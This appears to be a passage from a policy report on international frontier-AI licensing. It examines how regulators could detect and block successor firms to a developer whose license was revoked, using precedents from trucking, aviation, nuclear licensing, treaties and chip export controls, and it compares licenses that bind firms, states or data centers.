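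Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, no minimum number had to accept, and some had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection could still develop Pi and license its technology to others. Microsoft said it needed its own license only so that the new employees could use what they knew without being sued.

The CMA answered that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so the team is the core of the business. It found that the team's collective know-how would have been enough to make it an enterprise even without the license. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring people individually, and the team had continued Inflection's work on consumer products. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA had not considered this kind of hiring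 deal before.

By this reasoning, company E would have acquired at least part of A's business, even though A still existed and each of the 400 employees had signed a separate contract.

A gap in the work does not necessarily break continuity either. The CMA relied on a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company. Its ships stopped sailing in November 2011 and returned to service in August 2012 under the owner of the Channel Tunnel, with many of the former crew. The court upheld the finding that the buyer had acquired an enterprise. A similar approach would make it harder for a government to keep A's team together, wait a year and then present the team's work as new.

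However, the finding only gave the CMA the power to review the deal, which it then cleared because Inflection had been a weak competitor. A regulator might reasonably want stronger evidence before refusing a license. The CMA had unusually good evidence, including Microsoft's board papers and a transcript of the meeting at which Suleyman told staff about the move. A defense ministry would be unlikely to hand over the equivalent papers. The CMA sent its first questions three days after the announcement and reached its decision after five and a half months.

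### Trucking companies that come back under new names

A regulator may not know which applicants to investigate this closely. FMCSA faces this problem on a large scale because some trucking and bus companies re-register under a new identity to escape fines, shutdown orders or a bad safety record. Regulators call these companies chameleon carriers.

In August 2008, a bus crash near Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The operator was closely linked to a company that FMCSA had ordered off the road that June. At the time, a carrier could apply online with the same name, address, telephone number and officers as its closed predecessor, and FMCSA had no process for detecting the match. GAO (2009) later identified 20 bus companies that were probably earlier companies registered again. One of them, in California, displayed its closed predecessor's brochures and business cards on its counter.

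For its 2012 study, GAO compared each new applicant with every carrier that had registered since 1974. It gave each pair a score:

score = (name × officer) + 2 × SSN + 2 × EIN + 2 × D&B + phone + 0.5 × address

Each item is 1 if the two carriers match and 0 if they don't. SSN is a Social Security number, EIN an employer's tax number and D&B an identification number for businesses. GAO multiplied the company name by the officer's name because either match alone was common, so the pair adds a point only if both match. One applicant in 2009 shared a company name, officer and phone number with a carrier that FMCSA had ordered off the road. It scored 2, with one point for the name and officer together and one for the phone number.

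Rarer matches carry more weight. More than 10 million pairs shared an address, while only 201 shared a Social Security number. An AI authority could weight its evidence the same way, so that a shared training team or shared unpublished code counts far more than a shared data center.

GAO also required a motive. The older carrier must have had a bankruptcy, severe crash, fine, shutdown order or failing safety rating before the new one registered. One applicant matched an earlier carrier on six pieces of information, but GAO did not count it because the earlier carrier had no such history.

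To choose a threshold, GAO compared how often older carriers with and without a motive matched a new applicant. It reasoned that the two rates should be about the same if all the matches were coincidences or ordinary reorganizations. At a threshold of 1.5, which gave the highest ratios of any it tried, carriers with a motive were 2.6 times as likely to match an applicant in 2009 and 2.2 times as likely in 2010. These ratios suggest that the method detected some evasion, but bankrupt firms also have ordinary reasons to start again, so evasion may not explain the whole difference.

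The number of applicants with chameleon attributes rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years, GAO identified 5,640 such applicants out of about 326,000, or 1.7 percent. By the end of 2010, 18 percent of the 5,640 had been in a crash that injured or killed someone, compared with 6 percent of other applicants. Crashes involving the 5,640 caused 217 deaths.

The crash comparison suggests the method is useful, but GAO did not investigate how many of the 5,640 really were chameleons. It also included companies that had never operated or had soon closed. If more of these were among the other applicants, some of the difference in crashes would come from their spending less time on the road. The comparison still gave FMCSA a reason to look at the 5,640 first.

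### What FMCSA has changed since 2012

FMCSA adopted much of GAO's approach. According to GAO, the agency began testing the same scoring method in June 2013 and extended its screening to all new applicants in February 2016. A 2012 rule had already let FMCSA order a reincarnated carrier to stop operating, after an administrative review, and combine the carrier's records with its predecessor's. Under the current regulations, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the test is "substantial continuity" between the two carriers, so the agency no longer depends on each state's company law.

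The problem has continued despite these changes. In February 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced more proposals against chameleon carriers, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Rule Proposals Target Chameleon Carriers, CDL Training*. In May his department launched Motus, a new registration system. FMCSA (2026) says Motus will check the identity of every new applicant, and of about 800,000 existing registrants when they first log in, by comparing a photo of their face with a government document. It says Motus will also verify each company's address, officials and ownership structure. No available results yet show how many chameleon carriers the system stops.

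Such checks would be weaker against a state-backed developer. A government that wanted company E to look unconnected to A could issue new company numbers and genuine identity papers. An AI authority would need to match things that the government could not easily replace, such as researchers' publication records, chip serial numbers and the models themselves.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the applicants it flags if successors are rare. Suppose 40 developers apply for licenses and two are successors. The test catches 90 percent of successors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others:

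- successors flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- others flagged: 38 × 0.10 = 3.8
- share of flags that are correct: 1.8 ÷ 5.6 = 0.32

On average the authority would flag 5.6 applicants, and if it refused them all, it would turn away about two honest developers for each successor. There would also be a 19 percent chance that at least one of the two successors got through, assuming the test's mistakes are independent.

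The result depends heavily on who takes the test and on what the authority does next:

| Case | Successors flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 applicants, 2 successors | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| 10 applicants, 2 successors | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 40 applicants, 2 successors, with a second test of everyone flagged | 1.6 | 0.4 | 81% |

The second row shows what an authority might see if it tested only applicants that appeared after a revocation and had some connection to the revoked developer. GAO's motive requirement narrows the group in a similar way. The third row assumes, optimistically, that the second test is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. An honest company founded by A's former engineers could fail both a staff test and a code-style test for the same reason.

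The 90 percent figure would also be hard to establish, because an authority could measure the test's performance on careless evaders, such as the bus company with the old brochures, and then have to use it on a government that knew the scoring formula. A flag should therefore lead to a closer investigation. A regime with a few dozen applicants could investigate all of them this closely.

The share of a company's staff who came from A can help show whether it is A's successor. After the revocation, a rival with 3,000 employees might hire 150 people from A, who would make up 5 percent of its workforce. If company E has 500 employees and 400 came from A, the share is 80 percent. Although both companies employ many of A's former staff, only E looks like the same team.

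### Comparing the models

The weights offer evidence that doesn't depend on company records. If E's model began as a copy of A's, traces of the original may survive further training. Researchers have developed several tests for whether one model was derived from another, mostly to enforce the terms of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

One approach compares the models' weights. These start as random numbers, and training changes them without completely erasing the starting point. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models had started from separate sets of random numbers. Units inside a model can swap places without changing its answers, so the researchers made shuffled copies of one model and checked whether the original was more similar to the second model than the copies were. If the two models had started separately,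 the order of the units would be a coincidence, and the original would have no advantage over the copies.

They applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat the basic test by rearranging a model's units, so they built a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test was robust to such changes and could also detect partial copying. For example, it identified which parts of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had gone into a smaller model, Llama 3.2.

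An authority that could not get the weights might still be able to query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares models' outputs on the same prompts and checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models usually do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The first figure would be lower where derived models are rarer than in that collection, as among the 40 applicants. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

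A third method uses the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model tends to memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. If E's model has memorized A's data better the later A used it, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. The paper reports tests on more than 40 models that others had adapted from open ones. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The method requires A's training records and access to the probabilities E's model assigns to particular texts, which ordinary chatbot access doesn't provide.

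All three methods need something from Developer A, such as its weights, its training records or a working copy of its model. After a revocation, A might claim to have deleted this material. The authority could require every licensee to deposit it in advance, or to keep it in a secure facility where inspectors could run the comparison. A central store of frontier weights would attract thieves, so the second option looks safer.

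None of these tests would reliably identify a model that E trained from scratch. If E used new random numbers and reshuffled the data, its model would not share a starting point with A's, even if the same engineers had used the same code, data and chips. The test by Zhu and colleagues would correctly report no link, because it measures whether the models started separately, regardless of who trained them. The models' outputs might still be similar, especially if E had trained its model on A's answers, but models that learn from the same public data also resemble each other.

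A match can mislead too. If A had released its weights openly before the revocation, hundreds of unconnected companies might have built on them. The test would correctly link their models to A's, but that link would not make any of the companies A's successor. The test is therefore best at showing that an applicant lied about where its model came from, which could be a reason to refuse a license regardless of who founded the company.

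### Consent before a transfer

A developer could also skip the application stage by joining a company that already has a license. Developer A's team, for example, could move into a small licensed laboratory and expand it, so the authority would have no new company to examine. A cruder version exists in trucking, where a buyer can get a registration with no bad history by purchasing another carrier's number. FMCSA lists such sales among the frauds it is trying to stop.

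Section 50.80 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules prohibits transferring a reactor license, directly or through a change in who controls it, "unless the Commission gives its consent in writing" first. The new holder must provide the same information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant. The rule applies even if the reactor and its operators stay where they are. When the energy company Exelon separated its power plants into a new company, Constellation, it applied for consent in February 2021 and received it that November.

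An AI version would have to cover more than the license, because A would have no license to transfer after a revocation. The authority could also require consent before any weights, code or chips left the company, starting on the day it opened an investigation. The small licensed laboratory would need consent before a change of control or before taking over a large part of another developer's training team.

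Requiring consent works well for reactors because they cannot move and are hard to hide. Model weights are far easier to move, but the rule would still help because an unapproved copy would itself be a violation. If a lineage test later linked E's model to A's, the authority would not need to prove who planned the succession or who controlled E.

### Who has to prove the link

Regulators do much better when the applicant has to provide the evidence. GAO explains that a bus or household moving company must give FMCSA the information it needs to assess the company before it grants operating authority, and that FMCSA can refuse if it suspects the company is a chameleon. Once it has granted authority, FMCSA has to prove that the company is a chameleon. It had the resources to pursue only the most serious cases, some of which took years.

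Between August 2008 and May 2011, six specialists vetted 5,777 of these companies. They rejected 1,408, and another 594 withdrew. Some of the rejected applicants were unfit for other reasons or failed to reply, so the number of rejections doesn't measure how many chameleons the agency caught. A further 527 moving companies switched their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet at the time. Officials believed some had done so to avoid the checks but could not be certain. A government that moved A's work into an exempt military institute would exploit the same kind of gap.

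An AI authority should probably put the burden of proof on new applicants too, but proving that no connection exists is almost impossible. E could never show that its chief scientist had not spoken to an official at A. A fairer rule would require a fixed set of records, such as where the applicant's senior staff have worked, who pays for its computing power, and training logs from the first step onward. The logs could help show that E had not started from A's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method in which an inspector checks such records against saved versions of the model and reruns parts of the training.

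The burden of proof could shift once a developer has a license. A wrong decision would then close a working laboratory and cut off its customers, so the authority should have to prove succession unless the developer had lied in its application or skipped a required consent. This would encourage careful vetting at the start, but it would also give a state a reason to get several small laboratories licensed early and keep them in reserve. Later mass hiring would therefore need consent.

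### A license for a different developer

A state that loses its leading developer needs a lawful way to get another, or it will have less reason to stay in the regime. How different the new developer has to be should depend on why the old one lost its license. If the old developer's safeguards were too weak, a company with many of the same engineers might qualify after replacing the safeguards and having outsiders test the new ones. If the old developer's managers hid dangerous results from inspectors, the new company would need different managers, possibly with bans on the individuals responsible. If the government ordered the concealment, changing the company would not solve the problem.

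Under trucking law, if a chameleon carrier admits what it is, pays the penalties and comes into compliance, FMCSA can combine the two companies' records without a full legal process. Similarly, Company E could declare that it was continuing A's work, accept A's record and fix the violation before it trained anything. The authority could then issue a short-term license with frequent inspections. E would have less reason to hide its origins, although other developers might conclude that revocation would only cost them money and interrupt their work temporarily.

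A state that wanted to avoid A's record could instead sponsor company F, with new managers, new investors, a model trained from scratch and nobody from A. F would pass every test in good faith and deserve its license. Six months later, it could begin hiring A's training team, ten people at a time. The authority could count these hires together over two or three years and require a new application once A's former staff exceeded, say, a quarter of F's researchers. The authority would need access to F's payroll to detect this, and could still miss people who stayed on a university's payroll while working for F.

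## Licenses that bind states compared with licenses that bind firms

Company F, the clean new developer that gradually hires Developer A's training team, is hard to deal with because A's license bound only A. If the license had bound A's state, the authority would not need to track engineers as they changed employers. It would ask the state whether anyone in the country was doing frontier work that broke the rules, and the state would have to answer regardless of which company was involved.

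Under a license that binds a state, a whole country may be penalized for what one company did. Governments have had to choose between binding states and binding firms in aviation, arms control and seabed mining, and they have chosen differently each time.

### The case for binding the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. A law covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computation would probably have missed o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It would also miss dangers not tied to a single model, such as a poorly guarded training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. The company is responsible for all of these, and it changes more slowly than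 its products. American regulators have long treated banks and insurers this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

The sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The test for planned spending would help with successors because, unlike New York's revenue threshold, it would cover company E, the firm that A's chief scientist founded, as soon as E planned to spend that much. However, a company that inherited A's weights and code could avoid repeating much of A's spending. If E could run and improve A's model for $300 million a year, it would stay outside the law.

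Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about American domestic law, and their argument does not deal with a government that helps its own developer evade revocation. A domestic regulator can rely on its own country's courts and police to enforce its decisions, but an international authority would have to rely on those of the state where the developer works.

If Developer A is one of five licensed developers in its country and licenses bind firms, the managers who weakened A's safeguards lose their license and the other four companies carry on. That is fair, since a company's directors can make their own staff obey the rules but cannot control a rival. It also works reasonably well if the government had no part in the violation, because officials might then be content to see A's customers move to one of the other four. But if the state fund continues A's work through company D, the authority has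 to fall back on tests of control and continuity.

### The case for binding the state

Suppose instead that A's state had promised that nobody in its territory would train a frontier model below the agreed standard. Such training by company D, company E or a renamed developer A would break that promise in the same way. The authority would have to show that the training took place and in which country, but not who founded the company or what its managers intended.

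The government would also have a reason to police its own firms. If a license binds only A, the government loses little when A comes back as D, but it has much more at stake if the other four developers could lose their supply of foreign chips as a result. It also has better evidence than any outsider, because it can see tax records, payrolls and the company register. If Chinese officials had wanted to know how many of Nettrix's staff came from Sugon, they could probably have found out within days.

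If other countries penalize a state every time one of its developers breaks a rule, its regulator will be tempted not to report violations, and its compliant developers will want the regulator to keep quiet too. The penalty should therefore depend on how the state responds. A state that reports the violation, revokes the license and stops any successor from operating should lose nothing beyond the developer that broke the rule.

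### How an international body would certify states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization whose member states would agree on minimum standards and write them into their own laws. In the version the paper sketches, national regulators would license large models, the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.

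The organization would then assess each state's laws and its ability to enforce them. The model for these assessments is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and grades countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their legislation. States that passed would be certified, and the others would face the import bans and chip restrictions described earlier.

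Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a state can be certified only if its own law contains the trade restrictions. Punishing another country normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid applying them.

The paper reports that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. That is encouraging, but most of the pressure has fallen on smaller economies. In 2025 only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on FATF's blacklist. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country.

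For Developer A, the important detail is that the international organization would never revoke its license. The national regulator would do that, and the same regulator would decide on company D's application the next day. If it gave D a license, D would not be an unlicensed developer, and auditors who looked at the regulatory system as a whole might not notice one bad decision among several good ones. (If the government put the work under the army, the plan would not cover it at all.)

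The certification standards would therefore need their own rule on successors. A state might have to tell the organization about every new frontier license it granted within two years of a revocation, and explain why the new holder was not the old one. The continuity tests would apply again, but the state would have to carry them out and answer for the result.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar scheme that relies on chips. Only states that an international agency found compliant could import the most advanced chips, and a state that lost access could regain it by complying. The paper argues that restricting chips is a good way to enforce compliance because they go out of date within years or even months, so a country can't stockpile them for long, and because some steps in making them involve only one to three companies. The restriction would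 take effect slowly, though, because Developer A's two data centers would keep working with the chips they already had, and a successor could do a lot in the meantime.

### Bans on a whole country's airlines

In aviation, regulators already restrict companies because of their government's failings. The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated other countries' aviation authorities against international standards since 1992. If it puts a country in Category 2 for falling short of them, that country's airlines can keep their existing US flights but can't add new ones, and airlines without US flights can't start any.

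An airline in a Category 2 country would gain nothing by changing its name, because the new company could not begin service either. The airline's one way around the restriction is to lease aircraft and crews from a carrier in a country with a good rating, on the theory that a competent authority is supervising them. The AI equivalent would be for company D to buy access to a model trained and run by a properly supervised foreign developer. That seems acceptable as long as D could not obtain the weights.

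The FAA rated Mexico Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During those 28 months, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, although the FAA was criticizing Mexico's aviation authority, not the airlines' own safety. American airlines also had to stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on Mexican partners' planes. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its Category 1 rating. The penalty worked on a large neighbor, perhaps because it restricted new business but let existing flights continue.

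The European Union keeps a single list of airlines banned from its airspace, some because of the state that certifies them and others individually. After its June 2025 update, the list included 169 airlines. Of these, 142 (84 percent) were banned because the authorities of 17 states could not supervise them properly. A few others, such as Iraqi Airways and Air Zimbabwe, were banned for their own safety problems. A ban on a state covers every airline that its authority certifies, including any it certifies later.

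The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended the airline Hewa Bora after a fatal crash in July 2011, and FlyCongo succeeded it the following year. European officials did not need to prove the connection between the two airlines, because their ban on Congolese airlines already covered FlyCongo.

AI would be a harder case than aviation. A country can refuse foreign aircraft permission to land, and the airline then loses that business. Developer A's successor might work only for its own government and have no foreign sales to lose. Most of the 17 states on the EU list also had few flights to Europe, so Europeans lost little by banning their airlines.

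### Treaty duties that cover private companies

Arms control treaties generally bind states and leave them to control everyone else. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear work in its territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere," so a reactor's new owner is covered from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to write the treaty's bans into its criminal law, for companies as well as people, and to apply that law to its citizens abroad.

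How well these duties work depends on the governments carrying them out. The smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, where officials had no particular reason to look for them. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw private trade in nuclear weapons and to control the related materials. An AI licensing regime would need a similar requirement for countries with no frontier developer of their own, because an unlicensed one might go unnoticed there.

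Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its authorization and continuing supervision. In December 2017, American regulators turned down an application from Swarm Technologies, a California startup, because its satellites were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched four of them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The regulators fined it $900,000 in December 2018.

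Swarm had left the country only for the launch, so it was still an American company with American offices, and the US government could punish it. If its founders had moved the whole business to another country, it would have been less clear whose "national activity" the satellites were, since the treaty does not define the term.

### Seabed mining and The Metals Company

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the international seabed under the International Seabed Authority. A private company can get a contract to explore or mine there only if a member state sponsors it. The company must be a national of that state or under the effective control of that state or its nationals. If it is a national of one state but another state or its nationals control it, both states must sponsor it.

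Sponsorship makes the state responsible for supervising the company, but a state that has adopted suitable laws and enforces them is not liable for damage the company causes. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that poor countries have the same basic duty of supervision as rich ones. They were worried about sponsors of convenience, states that companies would choose for their light requirements.

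The rule on control has been weaker in practice than it looks. Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, which has explored part of the Pacific seabed since 2011. The company belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, but Canada does not sponsor the subsidiary. The authority has generally accepted the subsidiary's nationality as sufficient. If an AI regime did the same, Developer A could register a subsidiary in a small friendly state and ask that state to sponsor it.

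In March 2025, after years of waiting for rules that would allow commercial mining, The Metals Company announced that it would seek a permit from the United States instead of the authority. The United States has never joined the convention, and a 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine in international waters. In April, President Trump signed an order telling officials to speed up such permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later.

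The seabed authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorize mining there on its own, and several governments agreed. In July the authority's council asked its legal commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Nauru had signed a revised sponsorship agreement with the company in June and did not withdraw. In January 2026 the American agency combined its exploration and mining procedures, and the company applied again the next day, for a larger area. The agency was still reviewing that application in early 2026.

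The Metals Company turned to a different state for a license, although nobody had revoked its existing contract. It could do this because one powerful country had stayed outside the treaty and could offer its own license. Developer A could do the same if any country with enough chips and electricity refused to join the AI regime.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The Entity List took more than five years to reach Nettrix because it applied only to the companies it named. Other American controls depend on where a company is based. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

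The government did not always enforce this requirement for subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that the requirement covers a company located outside those countries if its ultimate parent is in one (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a report that Chinese firms had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, though that number comes from a single unnamed source. BIS (2026) let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

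A Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned. The rule of November 2026 extended the same test to renting. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies from the listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If Developer A came from a listed country and its successor wanted to rent 20,000 such chips, it would be over the threshold about 27 times:

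20,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 27

Splitting the work among several connected data centers does not avoid the rule, which counts them together. The rule can also apply to chips already delivered. National Law Review (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts using them for a covered customer, and that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Suppliers must find out who owns or controls a data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

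A test like this would have covered Nettrix and Suma on their first day, without an investigation, because both had their headquarters in China. It might not cover Aivres, because Inspur's 33 percent stake may not make Inspur the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight thinks the rule may count control as well as ownership, in which case it could cover Aivres. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, and investigators have not established who ultimately owns it.

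The rule may also be open to a court challenge from data center operators. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. An international regime could avoid this problem by writing the power to control rented computing into the treaty.

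### Moving the headquarters abroad

A test based on where a developer is headquartered stops a successor from escaping revocation by taking a new name in the same country, so its backers would look to move it abroad. A small company can relocate quickly. In mid-2025 the Chinese startup behind Manus, an AI system that carries out tasks for its users, moved its headquarters to Singapore with a few dozen technical staff and laid off many of its other employees.

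The table applies the American test to Developer A, on the assumption that A's home country is on the list.

| Successor | Where it is based | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company D, which the state fund owns | Home country | Covered |
| D's subsidiary in Singapore | Singapore, with a parent at home | Covered |
| Company E, after moving to Singapore with foreign investors | Singapore, with no parent at home | Not covered, unless someone at home controls it |
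| Singaporean company that trains a model for D | Singapore | Covered if the supplier knows who the model is for |
| Foreign developer that hires A's training team | Abroad | Not covered |

Company E is the difficult case because its directors could meet in Singapore while most of its 400 engineers stayed where they were and worked remotely. Its headquarters would then be abroad on paper, and the authority would have to argue about where E was really run from. It would again need the ownership and control tests that a country-based rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

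Where every state is bound, however, moving abroad only changes which government is responsible. If Singapore belonged to the regime, it would be responsible for licensing E and would risk its own certification by doing so carelessly. It might do this well, since it would have no stake in A's survival. But it would need to know A's record, so the regime should require the host to ask the home country and the authority before licensing a company whose founders or senior staff came from a developer that had lost its license.

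The main gap is host countries outside the regime. American officials have tried to address this by pressuring such countries. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Those measures would probably persuade a country that wanted to remain a data center hub, but they would not persuade one that could make its own chips.

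### Harm to companies that broke no rules

The most obvious objection to binding states is that innocent firms suffer, since the four other developers in A's country would lose chips and customers over a decision they had no part in. The American rule by design covers every Chinese company above the threshold, whatever its conduct. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction."

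Companies in third countries can suffer too. The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore, but exempts American-owned companies that report their shipments. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the likely result as a two-tier market in which local operators need licenses and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. An international authority that gave its leading members' companies this kind of advantage would struggle to convince anyone that its penalties were about safety.

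This harm is easier to defend if the government can end it quickly. The Mexican airlines could expect relief once their authority met the standard. The four developers would be in a similar position if their government could restore its certification by closing company D. They would also have a strong reason to demand the closure. Whether the government agreed would depend on their influence compared with that of the defense ministry or the state fund.

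### Penalties too large to use

A penalty on a whole country may be so costly for everyone that other governments never impose it, and the state behind A can take this into account. Suppose that continuing A's work is worth 10 to its government, in whatever units it prefers. Losing certification completely would cost it 100, but it thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that other countries would go through with it. A smaller penalty would cost 20 and has a 60 percent chance:

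- full loss of certification: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- smaller penalty: 0.60 × 20 = 12

Only the smaller penalty has an expected loss greater than the 10 the government would gain, so only that one should deter it. The figures are invented, but the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths suggests that the low probability of enforcing the larger penalty is realistic for a large economy. Penalties under a firm's license are more likely to be enforced, because other governments can refuse to deal with Developer A without disrupting much of their own trade.

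Automatic restrictions, as in the stronger version of certification, would make a large penalty more likely to take effect, but they would also remove the option of holding back when the evidence was poor. A legislature that had made them automatic could change the law again once its own companies began to lose sales.

### A state that leaves

A state can also leave the regime. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and its members have never agreed whether North Korea's was valid.

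Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left a scheme that certifies states, others might drop their automatic trade restrictions, and that a few large markets could start such a cascade. The countries most able to start one are also the most likely to have a frontier developer. A license that binds only firms gives a state less reason to leave, since the state would lose at most one developer if the license were revoked. But it does this by requiring very little of the state.

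The regime could make leaving less attractive by keeping a departing state's unmet obligations in force. If A's government withdrew after a violation, the other members could continue to withhold chips until it stopped the successor. This would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than it would hurt the United States, which designs most of the best ones, or any country that had built its own supply.

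### Designs between the two

One compromise, used in the EU's airline list, is to restrict a whole country but exempt companies that satisfy regulators individually. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let the national carrier Garuda and a few others return in 2009 after each had satisfied European officials, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Under the same approach, the four other developers in A's country could apply directly to the international authority and keep their access to chips. Company D could also apply, but it would have to show where its staff and model came from.

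A national quota would make the penalty smaller and more predictable. Each state would be allowed a fixed amount of frontier work, and a revocation would reduce that amount. Under a similar rule for Atlantic tuna, an international commission can deduct a country's excess catch from a later year's limit, and it can deduct 125 percent or more of the excess if the country overfishes in two consecutive periods.

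The closest precedent in AI is the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited how many advanced chips could go to particular countries (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Because the rule was one government's limit on its own exports, it is evidence that officials can write national quotas for chips, but not that states would accept them.

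Suppose that A's country has a quota of 100,000 chips for frontier work. Developer A uses 20,000 and the other four developers use 80,000 between them. After the revocation, the authority cuts the quota by 125 percent of A's share for three years:

100,000 − (1.25 × 20,000) = 75,000

If A's work stops, the other four companies lose 5,000 chips, about 6 percent of their total. If the government gives A's 20,000 chips to company D, only 55,000 remain for the four, and they lose 31 percent. The government can still bring A back this way, but it has to take the chips from companies that will complain loudly. If the cut were 100 percent of A's allotment, the four would lose nothing unless a successor appeared.

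The quota should count chips, not licenses. If the state went from five licenses to four, A's whole team could join one of the remaining developers without using another license. The quota also has to be close to the number of chips the country can use. A country with a quota of 150,000 chips and a use for 100,000 could lose 25,000 of its quota with no effect on its work, and every government would ask for such a margin when the quotas were negotiated. If A were a country's only frontier developer, the country would lose its entire industry, so it might need a small reserve to give to a new company after a full investigation.

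A third design would keep licenses for individual firms but add the state as a guarantor, as in seabed mining. The state where a developer is based would have to sign its license, as would any state that controls it. If A lost its license and company D appeared, the guarantor would have 90 days to stop D and would lose part of its quota if it failed. Company E in Singapore might need signatures from both Singapore and A's home country if the authority thought the home country still controlled it. The home country could abuse this by refusing to sign for engineers who had honestly left, so the authority would need the power to accept Singapore's signature alone.

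## Licenses that bind data centers and chips

If company E moved to Singapore on paper, two governments could spend months arguing over which of them was responsible for it. It would be easier to determine which government was responsible for the data center E rented, because the building stays at the same address when its owner changes. A regime could attach the license to that building or to each chip inside it. Revoking the license would then make frontier work there unlawful for Developer A, even under a new name, and for any company that later bought or rented the site.

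Assume that each of Developer A's two data centers holds half of its 20,000 chips.

### The permanent number on a ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, took this approach in 1987. Partly to prevent fraud, it introduced the permanent seven-digit ship number that the US Treasury later used to trace Iran's renamed ships. A rule adopted in 1994 made the number compulsory for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300.

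Shipping companies have numbers too. According to S&P Global, which assigns them, a company keeps its number when it changes its name. If it sells its ships and stops operating, the number stays with it, unused. A number like this would identify Developer A under a new name, but company E would get a different number. The ship's own number is a better model for a license that has to remain in force after a change of owner.

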